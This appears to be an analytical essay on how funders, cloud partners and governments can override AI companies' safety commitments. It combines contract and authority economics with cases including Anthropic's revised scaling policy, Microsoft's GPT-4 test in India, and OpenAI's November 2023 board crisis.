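# How a dominant party can override a partner's safety commitments, and how those commitments can be secured

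## The three parties to a commitment and where control comes from

AI companies make public safety promises, such as to test a model before release, to forbid certain uses, or to stop training if they cannot keep the model under control. States make similar promises to allies and lenders about military restraint or domestic reform. Many of these companies and states depend on another party for money, computing power or protection, and that party may want the promise broken.

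Suppose a laboratory announces that it will not release its next model until an outside body has tested it for dangerous abilities. The tests will take six weeks. The laboratory's main funder, which pays for its computers and appoints most of its directors, wants the model on sale in two weeks, ahead of a rival's, and orders the release. The directors object but then comply, and the laboratory releases the model untested.

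In this invented case, the laboratory is the subordinate partner, meaning the party that made the commitment but is owned by another party or depends on it for money, computing power, market access or security. The funder is the dominant party, meaning the organisation or state that can seriously harm a partner's interests, or decide for it, when the two disagree. The public is the beneficiary, because the laboratory promised the test to protect it. In other cases, the beneficiary may be users, a regulator or an ally. The laboratory's promise is a declared commitment, meaning a public promise about safety, governance or reform, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

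An organisation's role can change from one relationship to another. The funder may itself be the subordinate partner of a government that decides where it can sell its products. A funder that has never given an order is still the dominant party if it could give one and enforce it. The beneficiary is usually absent when the other two parties make the decision. It learns of the release afterwards and often cannot tell which of them broke the promise.

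### Override and what resembles it

An override is an act by the dominant party that stops the subordinate partner from keeping a commitment it would otherwise have kept. A reversal is the withdrawal or rewriting of a commitment, whether another party forced it or the promiser chose it. Either can happen without the other. In the invented case, the promise is still on the laboratory's website after the release, so there is an override but no reversal. If the funder had made the laboratory delete the promise first, there would have been both. If a laboratory deletes its promise unprompted, there is a reversal but no override.

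The right remedy depends on why the laboratory skipped the test. If it chose to, the public needs a way to bind the laboratory. If the funder forced it to, a stricter promise from the laboratory would change nothing, because the laboratory was willing to keep the old one.

A dropped promise counts as an override if the partner would have kept it without the dominant party's act, and as a reversal if the partner would have dropped it anyway. The test removes only that act, and leaves in place the rivals, rising costs and bad news that every promise meets. Minutes, drafts and dates are the natural evidence, together with who first proposed the change. The test is harder to apply when a laboratory drops its promise because it expects an order that has not yet come. If the funder has given a signal, for instance by dismissing the head of another laboratory over the same issue, the signal is the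 act and the case may count as an override. If the laboratory was only guessing, the case is a reversal, although dependence on the funder shaped it. This line is somewhat artificial, but it is easier for outsiders to apply because they can look for an act, whereas they can rarely verify what a laboratory feared.

Whether a renegotiation is freely agreed depends on whether the partner could have refused and kept what it was already entitled to. A funder that offers an extra grant in return for a shorter test is bargaining, because the laboratory can decline and carry on as before. If the funder instead threatens to withhold an instalment it already owes, it is using coercion, which means getting a party to act by threatening to leave it worse off than it is entitled to be. Even a free bargain between funder and laboratory does not cancel the promise to the public, who took no part in the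 bargain and may still have a complaint against both of them.

Ordinary supervision is what is most often mistaken for an override, since funders and parent organizations give instructions all the time. An instruction is ordinary supervision if the partner can obey it and still do what it promised. A funder can demand monthly accounts, or prefer a different testing body of equal competence, without undermining the commitment. But a funder that approves every budget line except the fee for the test does undermine it, even if the paperwork looks routine.

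### Where control comes from

A dominant party needs some means of getting its way, and there are seven main ones:

- Voting shares let their holder choose the directors: a parent that owns a laboratory outright, as Google owns DeepMind, can replace a board that insists on a test.
- Board seats bring a vote, or at least a place in the room: an investor's director can argue against delaying a model before the laboratory has announced any delay.
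- Staged funding keeps part of the money back: a developer that must raise its next instalment before its next training run has reason to avoid a quarrel.
- Cloud computing can be a single point of dependence: a developer that trains everything in one company's data centres cannot quickly move.
- Licences to the technology give the licensee a way round its partner: it may deploy a model that the developer would rather hold back.
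- Dependence on one customer works without any ownership: a start-up that sells mainly to one ministry may have to choose between its usage limits and its payroll.
- Legal power belongs to states: a government can bar a chip maker from supplying a laboratory.

Ownership gives broader control than the other sources do. No contract covers every event, and the owner normally holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. A cloud supplier or a customer has to rely on specific contract terms or on what it could refuse to do next.

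Most such terms are confidential. The fullest public account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies behind three partnerships to provide information. The publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

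Investments on that scale did not always come with voting rights. According to press reports that the staff cite, Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. The investors obtained a mixture of smaller rights, including equity and shares of revenue. At least one partnership lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gives the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. When Microsoft gave up the observer seat, a spokesperson said it would still receive information from OpenAI.

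Other terms more directly affect when and where a model is released. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The staff call this parity. As far as their account shows, the term wasn't drafted with safety in mind, but it would obstruct a developer that had promised to try a model first on its own platform, where it could watch for misuse. It is still much weaker than a right to order a release.

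The developers had also agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It lowers the investor's risk, since the money comes back as revenue, and it can make it harder for the developer to leave. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner defaulted. The developer would have no similar fallback if the supply stopped.

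Control also comes from access to the technology. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code, and some included rights to commercialise them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." A partner with such rights loses less than the developer if the partnership ends, and both sides know this when they disagree.

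All this is evidence that investors could affect a safety promise, but not that any of them did. The staff were studying competition, wrote that companies had used their rights to varying degrees, and disclaimed any formal legal analysis. Their information from the companies ends in September 2024, and heavy redactions hide many of the exact terms. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak also withheld full support, in Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

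### A hard case: Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a prominent safety commitment in the same week that a powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, was threatening the company.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, such as real help in making biological weapons. The original text, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces, acknowledged that this system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reads the commitment as covering deployment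 as well as development.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Some promises to delay remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them.

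Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

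In the policy document, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was therefore giving up a promise because of a situation it expected to face, which makes its reasoning harder to check than if the situation had already arisen.

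Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift usage restrictions, the contract terms by which a supplier forbids certain uses of its model. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that he threatened the company with the loss of a $200 million contract and with what amounted to a government blacklist. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on AI-controlled weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which had to do with pausing the training of new models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* dates both the policy change and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Tuesday 24 February.

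Some coverage suggested that the two events were connected. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", but the article's passage on the two events links them only by their timing. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), an early version of the CNN story, said it was unclear whether they were related. In the updated version, Duffy and Eadicicco cited a source familiar with the matter who said the policy change was separate and unrelated. The source is anonymous and may well be close to the company, so the denial deserves only modest weight.

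Better evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the release, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly because the old policy had design flaws. He argued that its higher safeguards could not be ready in time without a pause that might last years, and that a pause by one company would probably do little good while the evidence of danger stayed ambiguous. Karnofsky is defending his own work, but his account is specific, and it places the origin of the change many months before the ultimatum. The dispute may still have affected the timing.

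On this evidence the change was a reversal, and nothing establishes that it was an override. The case also shows why the counterfactual question needs a fixed meaning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Without competitors, Anthropic might have kept its pledge. But no competitor gave it orders or had the power to decide for it, and a government that declines to regulate does not stop a company from pausing. If market pressure counted as an override, almost every broken promise in a competitive industry would be one, and we could no longer use the word to identify someone whose conduct could be changed.

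The beneficiaries who relied on the pledge were still let down by the party that made it, and they would have been no better protected without the Pentagon. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later, but he still considered them broken.

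After dropping the pledge, Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, announced the pause and proposed principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reported that the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026). The pause applied to release, whereas the old pledge had also covered training. Because the pause was at the company's discretion, the company can end it, and so can anyone with the power to decide for the company.

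### When an override is justified

An override, as defined here, is not necessarily wrong. Karnofsky observed that a binding commitment can tie a company to something that turns out to be bad for safety, and an outsider who overrides such a commitment can make things safer. For example, a subsidiary might promise, in the name of openness, to publish the full workings of its next model. If its parent discovers that the model gives substantial help with making a nerve agent and forbids publication, the parent is right, though this is still an override because the subsidiary would have kept its word. Likewise, if a supplier has promised its customers that no inspector will ever see its safety records, an elected legislature may require inspection to protect people who were never its customers.

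Almost any dominant party can offer a justification. The funder in the invented case might say that a careless rival was about to capture the market and that the public would be safer with the laboratory in the lead. This is close to the argument Anthropic made about itself, and it may be true. But the funder profits from the release, and others will bear most of the harm if it has misjudged the model. The parent that blocks publication gives up some advantage and bears the consequences of its caution. An elected government is accountable, at least in principle, to the people the commitment was meant to protect.

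That accountability supports a government's authority to decide, but it does not settle which methods the government may use. A statute that legislators debate in public and courts can review is more legitimate than a minister's private threat to cancel a contract, even where both would produce the same result.

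## Why a controlled party's promise is hard to believe

Anyone relying on the laboratory's promise of a six-week test has to predict what the funder will do when the test becomes expensive. The laboratory's sincerity matters, but the funder may make the final decision. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this problem more generally, mostly in ordinary firms, asking whether a party that keeps the power to overrule another can credibly promise not to use it.

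### What an owner keeps

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which they call the residual control right. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

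A safety agreement can easily have a similar gap. Suppose the funder has agreed in writing to no general release before the test is complete. Two weeks into the test, it proposes a "preview" for ten thousand paying customers. If the agreement has no term on previews, whoever owns the model decides whether it goes ahead. A longer contract would cover previews, but nobody can list in advance every form a release might take or every ability a future model might have.

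Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot commit to intervening only when intervention does some good. In their example, firm A buys its supplier B, keeps B's old owner on as manager, pays the subsidiary the same price as before and lets the manager keep the subsidiary's profit. If A could then commit to leaving B alone except where interference helped, a merger would never do any harm and nothing would limit the size of firms. But an enforceable promise of restraint would have to list the powers A was giving up, and residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could list in enough detail.

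The funder's power to intervene can make the laboratory's promise less valuable even if the funder never gives an order. In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract that settles only who owns what. Each then puts effort that no court can measure into the relationship, and later they decide how to use the assets. By then the options are clear, so they can renegotiate and reach the arrangement that is best for the two of them together. But ownership affects how they divide the gains, since an owner can refuse a deal and use its asset as it likes. A manager who expects a small share has less reason to put in effort at the start. Likewise, the laboratory's staff have less reason to spend a year building a good test if they expect the funder to cut it short.

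Renegotiation is less reassuring for a safety commitment than for a print run. The laboratory could offer the funder extra revenue in return for the full six weeks, and the funder might accept. But the bargain is efficient only for the parties to it. If an early release would profit both companies and endanger the public, they would agree to release early.

Grossman and Hart point out that ownership is never absolute. An owner may need a lender's approval to sell a machine used as collateral, and a government can take away an owner's rights. An owner can also give up a specific right by contract. A safety commitment is most likely to hold when the parties can describe precisely which decision it protects and someone can enforce it.

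### Formal and real authority

Owners leave most decisions to other people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose.

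In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. Investigating takes effort, and more effort brings a better chance of learning what every project would yield. A superior who has learned this picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who has learned nothing accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and the subordinate's favourite is worth at least something to her. In that case the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

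The subordinate therefore gets his way only if he knows the payoffs and the superior does not. If the superior learns them with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1−E)e. As an invented example, suppose e is 0.5 for the laboratory. If the funder rarely looks into model releases, so that E is 0.2, the laboratory's choice prevails 40 percent of the time. If the funder hires its own evaluators and E rises to 0.8, the figure falls to 10 percent, even though no contract, share or board seat has changed. The laboratory would probably also investigate less, because its findings would count less often.

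A long record of independence may therefore show only that the owner was busy or did not understand the models. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates real authority, including superiors with too much to supervise, decisions too urgent for a proper inquiry, and several superiors who each gain little from stepping in. These conditions can change quickly once a laboratory's models become its funder's main product. Deference also requires the two parties' aims to be fairly close, and a six-week delay while a rival prepares to launch can make those aims diverge.

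The power to override can also discourage communication. Aghion and Tirole show that when aims differ enough, a subordinate may tell a superior less if she has formal authority, for fear that she will abuse that authority once she is well informed. A laboratory that expects its funder to override it has a reason to withhold early test results, including ones the funder ought to see. When aims are close, subordination can instead encourage communication.

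Aghion and Tirole also accept that a superior can transfer formal authority permanently, for example through a contract that gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) deny that this is possible inside an organisation. They assert that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and a boss can delegate only informally.

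Baker and colleagues disagree with Aghion and Tirole, and which account fits better depends on whether anyone outside the hierarchy can stop the boss. If the funder can dismiss a safety director, the director has only the authority the funder chooses to leave in place, as Baker and colleagues describe. Aghion and Tirole's account fits better when a commitment is entrenched, meaning that changing it requires the consent of someone the dominant party does not control.

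### When a superior leaves a decision alone

Informal delegation can still last. Baker and colleagues describe it as a self-enforcing relational contract, an understanding that no court would uphold but that both sides keep because the relationship is worth more to them than the gain from breaking it. A superior who delegates in this way keeps the power to take the decision back, so the delegation lasts only while reversing it would cost her more than she would gain. In a simplified form of this comparison, with a term added for penalties, the dominant party leaves a commitment alone if

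G ≤ [δ/(1−δ)](V−W) + pL

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the one-time gain from the override, such as the profit from launching before a rival.
- V is the dominant party's yearly payoff while its partner trusts it, and W is its yearly payoff once that trust has gone. The difference, V−W, is what trust is worth each year, for instance in candid reports and in researchers who stay.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the dominant party puts on next year's money compared with this year's. It is lower if the party is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.
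- p is the chance that the dominant party suffers a penalty for the override, and L is the size of that penalty.

The fraction comes from adding up each year's loss. If the dominant party overrides today, it loses V−W next year, which it values at δ(V−W) now. The same loss a year later counts for δ²(V−W), and so on. If trust never returns, the total is δ/(1−δ) times V−W.

Suppose that the laboratory's trust is worth $2 million a year to the funder and that δ is 0.9. The fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so trust is worth $18 million in all. If there is no penalty and the funder stands to gain $30 million by skipping the test, it will skip it, even if it was sincere when it told the laboratory that it would never interfere.

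Either of two changes would save the test. If the funder were more patient, with δ at 0.95, the fraction would be 19 and trust would be worth $38 million, more than the funder could gain. If δ stayed at 0.9 but the funder faced a 0.5 probability (p) of a $30 million penalty (L), the expected penalty of $15 million would bring the total to $33 million.

Delay makes a penalty weaker than the condition implies, because the condition treats it as paid immediately. If a court took three years to reach judgment, the expected $15 million would be worth about $11 million today. That would lower the total to about $29 million, and the funder would skip the test after all. The parties can also create a penalty themselves. Each gives the other something valuable, which it forfeits if it breaks its word. Economists call this an exchange of hostages.

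Assuming that trust never returns makes the promise look more believable. If the laboratory trusted the funder again after three years, the loss of trust would cost the funder only about $5 million in today's terms. A partner that depends on the dominant party for computing power may have little choice but to trust it again.

These figures are invented, and no outsider could estimate the real ones very precisely. The condition is more useful for judging proposed remedies, because a remedy works only if it changes at least one of the condition's terms. Firmer wording, for instance, helps only if it makes a penalty more likely or the loss of trust more damaging.

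### Why a promise can hold for years and then fail

The funder's gain from overriding the promise varies from year to year. In a quiet year, the test might delay a minor update and cost the funder $1 million, so the funder lets the test go ahead. After several such years, the public comes to trust the promise. But if the funder has never stood to gain more than $5 million from an override, the record shows only that it can resist gains up to that size. The record is poor evidence of what the funder will do when it stands to gain $30 million.

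G rises as AI systems become more valuable, because a delay forfeits what the model would have earned. Holding back a model for six weeks costs $6 million if it would earn $1 million a week, and $30 million if it would earn $5 million a week. An early launch may also win customers who would otherwise have settled on a rival. Some of the abilities that make a model valuable can also make it dangerous. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, is useful both to people who repair systems and to people who attack them. The funder may therefore most want to skip the test when the public most needs it.

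Growth does not always weaken a promise. If the gain from override, the yearly value of trust and the penalty all doubled, the funder's decision would stay the same. Expected growth in the value of trust can strengthen the promise. In the example with δ at 0.9, a funder that expected this value to grow by 5 percent a year would put its total at about $34 million and would leave the test alone.

The promise becomes hard to believe when G, the gain from override, rises faster than the other terms. A penalty set in an old contract stays the same while the models become more valuable. The funder may also believe that one launch will decide the market, after which it will need the laboratory less. Or the new model may do work that the funder used to need the laboratory's staff for, so their trust matters less to the funder just as the gain from override peaks.

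Repeated dealings do not necessarily solve this problem. In Aghion and Tirole's account, they let a superior build a reputation for intervening only in matters that are relatively important to her. Staff may be content to work under a funder with that reputation, but it does not protect a safety test that could block the funder's most profitable product.

The funder's promise not to override the laboratory can fail earlier if the laboratory expects it to fail. If the laboratory can see that next year's model will be valuable enough for the funder to override it, it has less reason to be open with the funder this year. The funder then has less trust to lose, so a smaller gain is enough to tempt it.

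### Two experiments on giving up authority

So far we have assumed that the dominant party cares only about its payoff. Experiments suggest that people also value being in charge, which would make them slower to give up a decision than if they cared about the payoff alone.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game. The 504 players, mostly students in Zurich, earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs (about $35) in the main sessions. Each player was either a principal or an agent for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The pair faced 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One hidden card paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing. The face-up card paid each player 10. The principal started with the right to choose the card and could transfer it irrevocably to the agent.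 Both players then paid for a chance to see all the cards, and the player without the right to choose recommended a card to the other.

The experimenters varied what each player earned from the other's favourite card. When the agent's favourite paid the principal only 20 points, theory predicted that she would keep the right to choose, and principals usually did. When it paid her 35, she did better by giving the right away, because the agent would search harder and she would lose little from his choice. Theory predicted that principals would then always delegate, but in the two versions of the game with that payoff, they did so only 35.5 and 42.7 percent of the time. They earned 30.4 and 44.5 percent more, on average, in rounds when they delegated than in rounds when they did not.

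Principals often kept control even when their own estimates implied that they would do better by delegating, so mistaken expectations do not explain their reluctance. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agents would search. Based on these estimates, those who kept control would have done better to delegate in 68 percent of cases in one version of the experiment and 92 percent in the other. Inexperience does not explain much either. In a 50-round game with larger rewards for delegating, principals delegated in only 56.5 percent of the last 25 rounds. They seem to have disliked being overruled, since those who delegated and then saw the agent disregard their findings were less likely to delegate again. Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals may have wanted to avoid regret.

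Principals who kept the right and learned where the cards were chose their own favourite every time. The condition predicts this behaviour, because players had a new random partner in each round and trust therefore had almost no future value. Depending on the version, between 30 and 50 percent of the players without the right made no effort to search, even though a small effort cost very little and was nearly always worthwhile. Grossman and Hart's managers also hold back effort when they lack control, but they do so out of self-interest, whereas these players lost money by it.

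Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, set out to measure how much people value control itself. In their experiment, a principal held the right to choose a project and the effort that determined its chance of success. She stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand over that right. At that minimum, she was indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up, and each option amounted to a lottery with its own odds and prizes. Later, she put a cash value on each lottery, presented without mention of the earlier game.

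If principals had placed no value on control itself, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from delegating 16.7 percent more, so they had been giving up money to stay in control. This held across ten versions of the game, and they gave up more when the stakes were higher.

Such a preference could change a close decision. In the earlier example, a funder would gain $16 million from an override but holds back because the laboratory's trust is worth $18 million. If the funder also valued having its way at a sixth of the gain, the override would be worth about $18.7 million, and it would go ahead. This example stretches the finding, since Bartling and colleagues measured the value of holding a right, not of using it against someone.

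Experiments in which students play for small sums can show that a taste for control exists after allowing for money, risk and expectations, but not how strong it is on a board of directors or in a ministry, where several people share the decision, lawyers review it and the stakes are much larger. It may be weaker there, because organisations can remove managers who waste money, or stronger, because people who enjoy control seek such posts. Bartling and colleagues found that the taste for control grew with the stakes and take this as a sign that it matters outside the laboratory, but they could test only stakes that a research budget allows.

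Their evidence from real companies is anecdotal. In 1998 a planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham failed because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. Not everyone wants more authority, however. Angst and Borowiecki's *Delegation and Motivation* (2011) reports an experiment with 130 subjects in which agents did not favour delegation and saw the decision as a burden.

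In Fehr and colleagues' game, the transfer of authority was also final, whereas a funder that delegates informally can change its mind. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often dominant parties override their partners. They are better evidence of whether a dominant party would agree to give up the power to override them, and many principals in the game refused even when agreeing would have earned them more.

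### Reputation with other partners

The main objection to this pessimism is that a dominant party usually has more than one partner. A cloud company that cancels one developer's safety test may also lose the trust of the other developers it supplies. If each developer's trust is worth $18 million, as in the example, losing the trust of one more would raise the cost of the override to $36 million, and the company would not cancel the test.

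This works only if the other partners find out about the override. They will probably hear if a funder dismisses a board, but not if it quietly declines to pay for a test. Investment terms are mostly confidential, and an overridden partner may keep silent because it still needs the money. Even a well-documented case can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's dropped pledge showed.

The other partners must also be able to leave. A developer tied to one company's data centres may be appalled by what it sees but stay anyway, and a small state that relies on a stronger one for its defence may be just as unable to leave. The distrust of such partners costs the dominant party very little. If it cost $0.5 million a year for each partner instead of $2 million, each partner's trust would be worth $4.5 million in all, and it would take seven such partners to outweigh a gain of $30 million.

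Partners also punish the dominant party for threatening their own interests, which may differ from the public's. A developer with no safety test of its own has little reason to object when its supplier cancels another developer's test. If the dominant party changes its rules for every partner at once, it risks losing more trust but also gains something from each partner.

Grossman and Hart leave reputation out of their model. They note that it would help enforce unwritten understandings whether two firms are separate or under one owner, so its bearing on ownership is unclear. A parent company that wants to protect its reputation may well leave its subsidiary's safety test alone, but so might an outside investor with the same reputation, and the investor has fewer ways to interfere. A developer's ability to resist an outside investor depends mostly on its alternatives. Anthropic is backed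 by both Amazon and Google, so it can resist either of them more easily than a developer with a single supplier could, although its spending commitments to both make this harder.

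## How a company overrides a partner's commitments without threats

A dominant party can override a partner's commitment without threatening anyone. It can bypass the body whose approval the commitment requires, or make that body's decision too damaging to uphold. It can also refuse to make a safeguard permanent, move the team that made the commitment into its own organisation, or replace the commitment's wording. Each method has a documented case involving Microsoft or Google, but the evidence that an override took place is much stronger in some cases than in others.

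### Bypassing: the test of GPT-4 in India

Bypassing a commitment means going ahead without an approval it requires. This is easiest when the dominant party already holds the technology, because its partner then has nothing to hand over and may not know that the approval was skipped.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. For each review, their staff recorded the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. By then the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own later review of how a model behaved inside a particular product. On paper, neither company could release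 a powerful new model to users until both had examined it.

In 2022, before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India. The main account is a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on 7 April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. Windows Central, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives much the same account and adds that an employee told the director.

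Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The claim that OpenAI advised against the tests is less certain, because it rests on the *New Yorker*'s reporting.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of it at the time. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, lists the chief executive's failure to tell the board among the directors' reasons for distrusting him. This implies that Altman knew before they did. Both accounts could be right if he found out after the test and before the meeting. If he knew earlier and kept quiet, he helped Microsoft bypass the check.

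This case fits the definition of an override fairly well. If OpenAI did advise against the test, it would presumably have kept the model from users until the board had cleared it, and Microsoft's test prevented that. Microsoft also broke its own commitment, since the board belonged to both companies.

Little seems to have happened afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored." In 2023 OpenAI accepted another $10 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft had little reason to leave the commitment alone, because the expected penalty was close to zero and OpenAI's distrust did Microsoft little harm while OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and data centres.

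Microsoft had some justification for running a trial. Bing was its own product, and Microsoft would have had to answer for whatever the chatbot told people. It also had experience with such trials. In a statement to Semafor for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, the company said that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. A small release can expose faults that testers miss, and Microsoft's 2023 paper presents gradual release as a safety measure. These would have been good arguments to put to the joint board, but they do not explain why Microsoft could not wait for the board's answer.

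Two other disputes about the same board are easy to confuse with the Indian test. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The second dispute came up in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review.

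Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the lawyer put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance for Musk's side. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the claim was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

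In both disputes the accused is OpenAI's own chief executive, so neither is a case of Microsoft overriding OpenAI. Microsoft could have used the joint board to protect OpenAI's commitment from OpenAI's management by insisting on every review. But Microsoft had itself skipped a review when that suited its own product, so it was badly placed to insist.

### Making resistance too costly: OpenAI's board in November 2023

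A dominant party can also let its partner make a decision, then make it ruinous to uphold. OpenAI's directors had the undisputed right to dismiss their chief executive. They did so on 17 November 2023, but within five days they had agreed to reinstate him.

OpenAI had committed to keeping a nonprofit board in control of the whole organisation, including the profit-making company in which Microsoft had invested. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors." The board's power over the chief executive was central to that control. Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him, and Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties.

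McCauley said the concerns behind Altman's dismissal included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. The board had come to doubt whether it could trust what Altman told it, and a part-time board that cannot trust its chief executive has few other ways to find out what the company is doing. Publicly, however, the directors said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

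Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* gave a contemporary account of what followed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in solidarity. Weekend talks about bringing both men back failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced a new research division for Altman and Brockman to run. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter calling on the directors to resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, and Toner and McCauley left.

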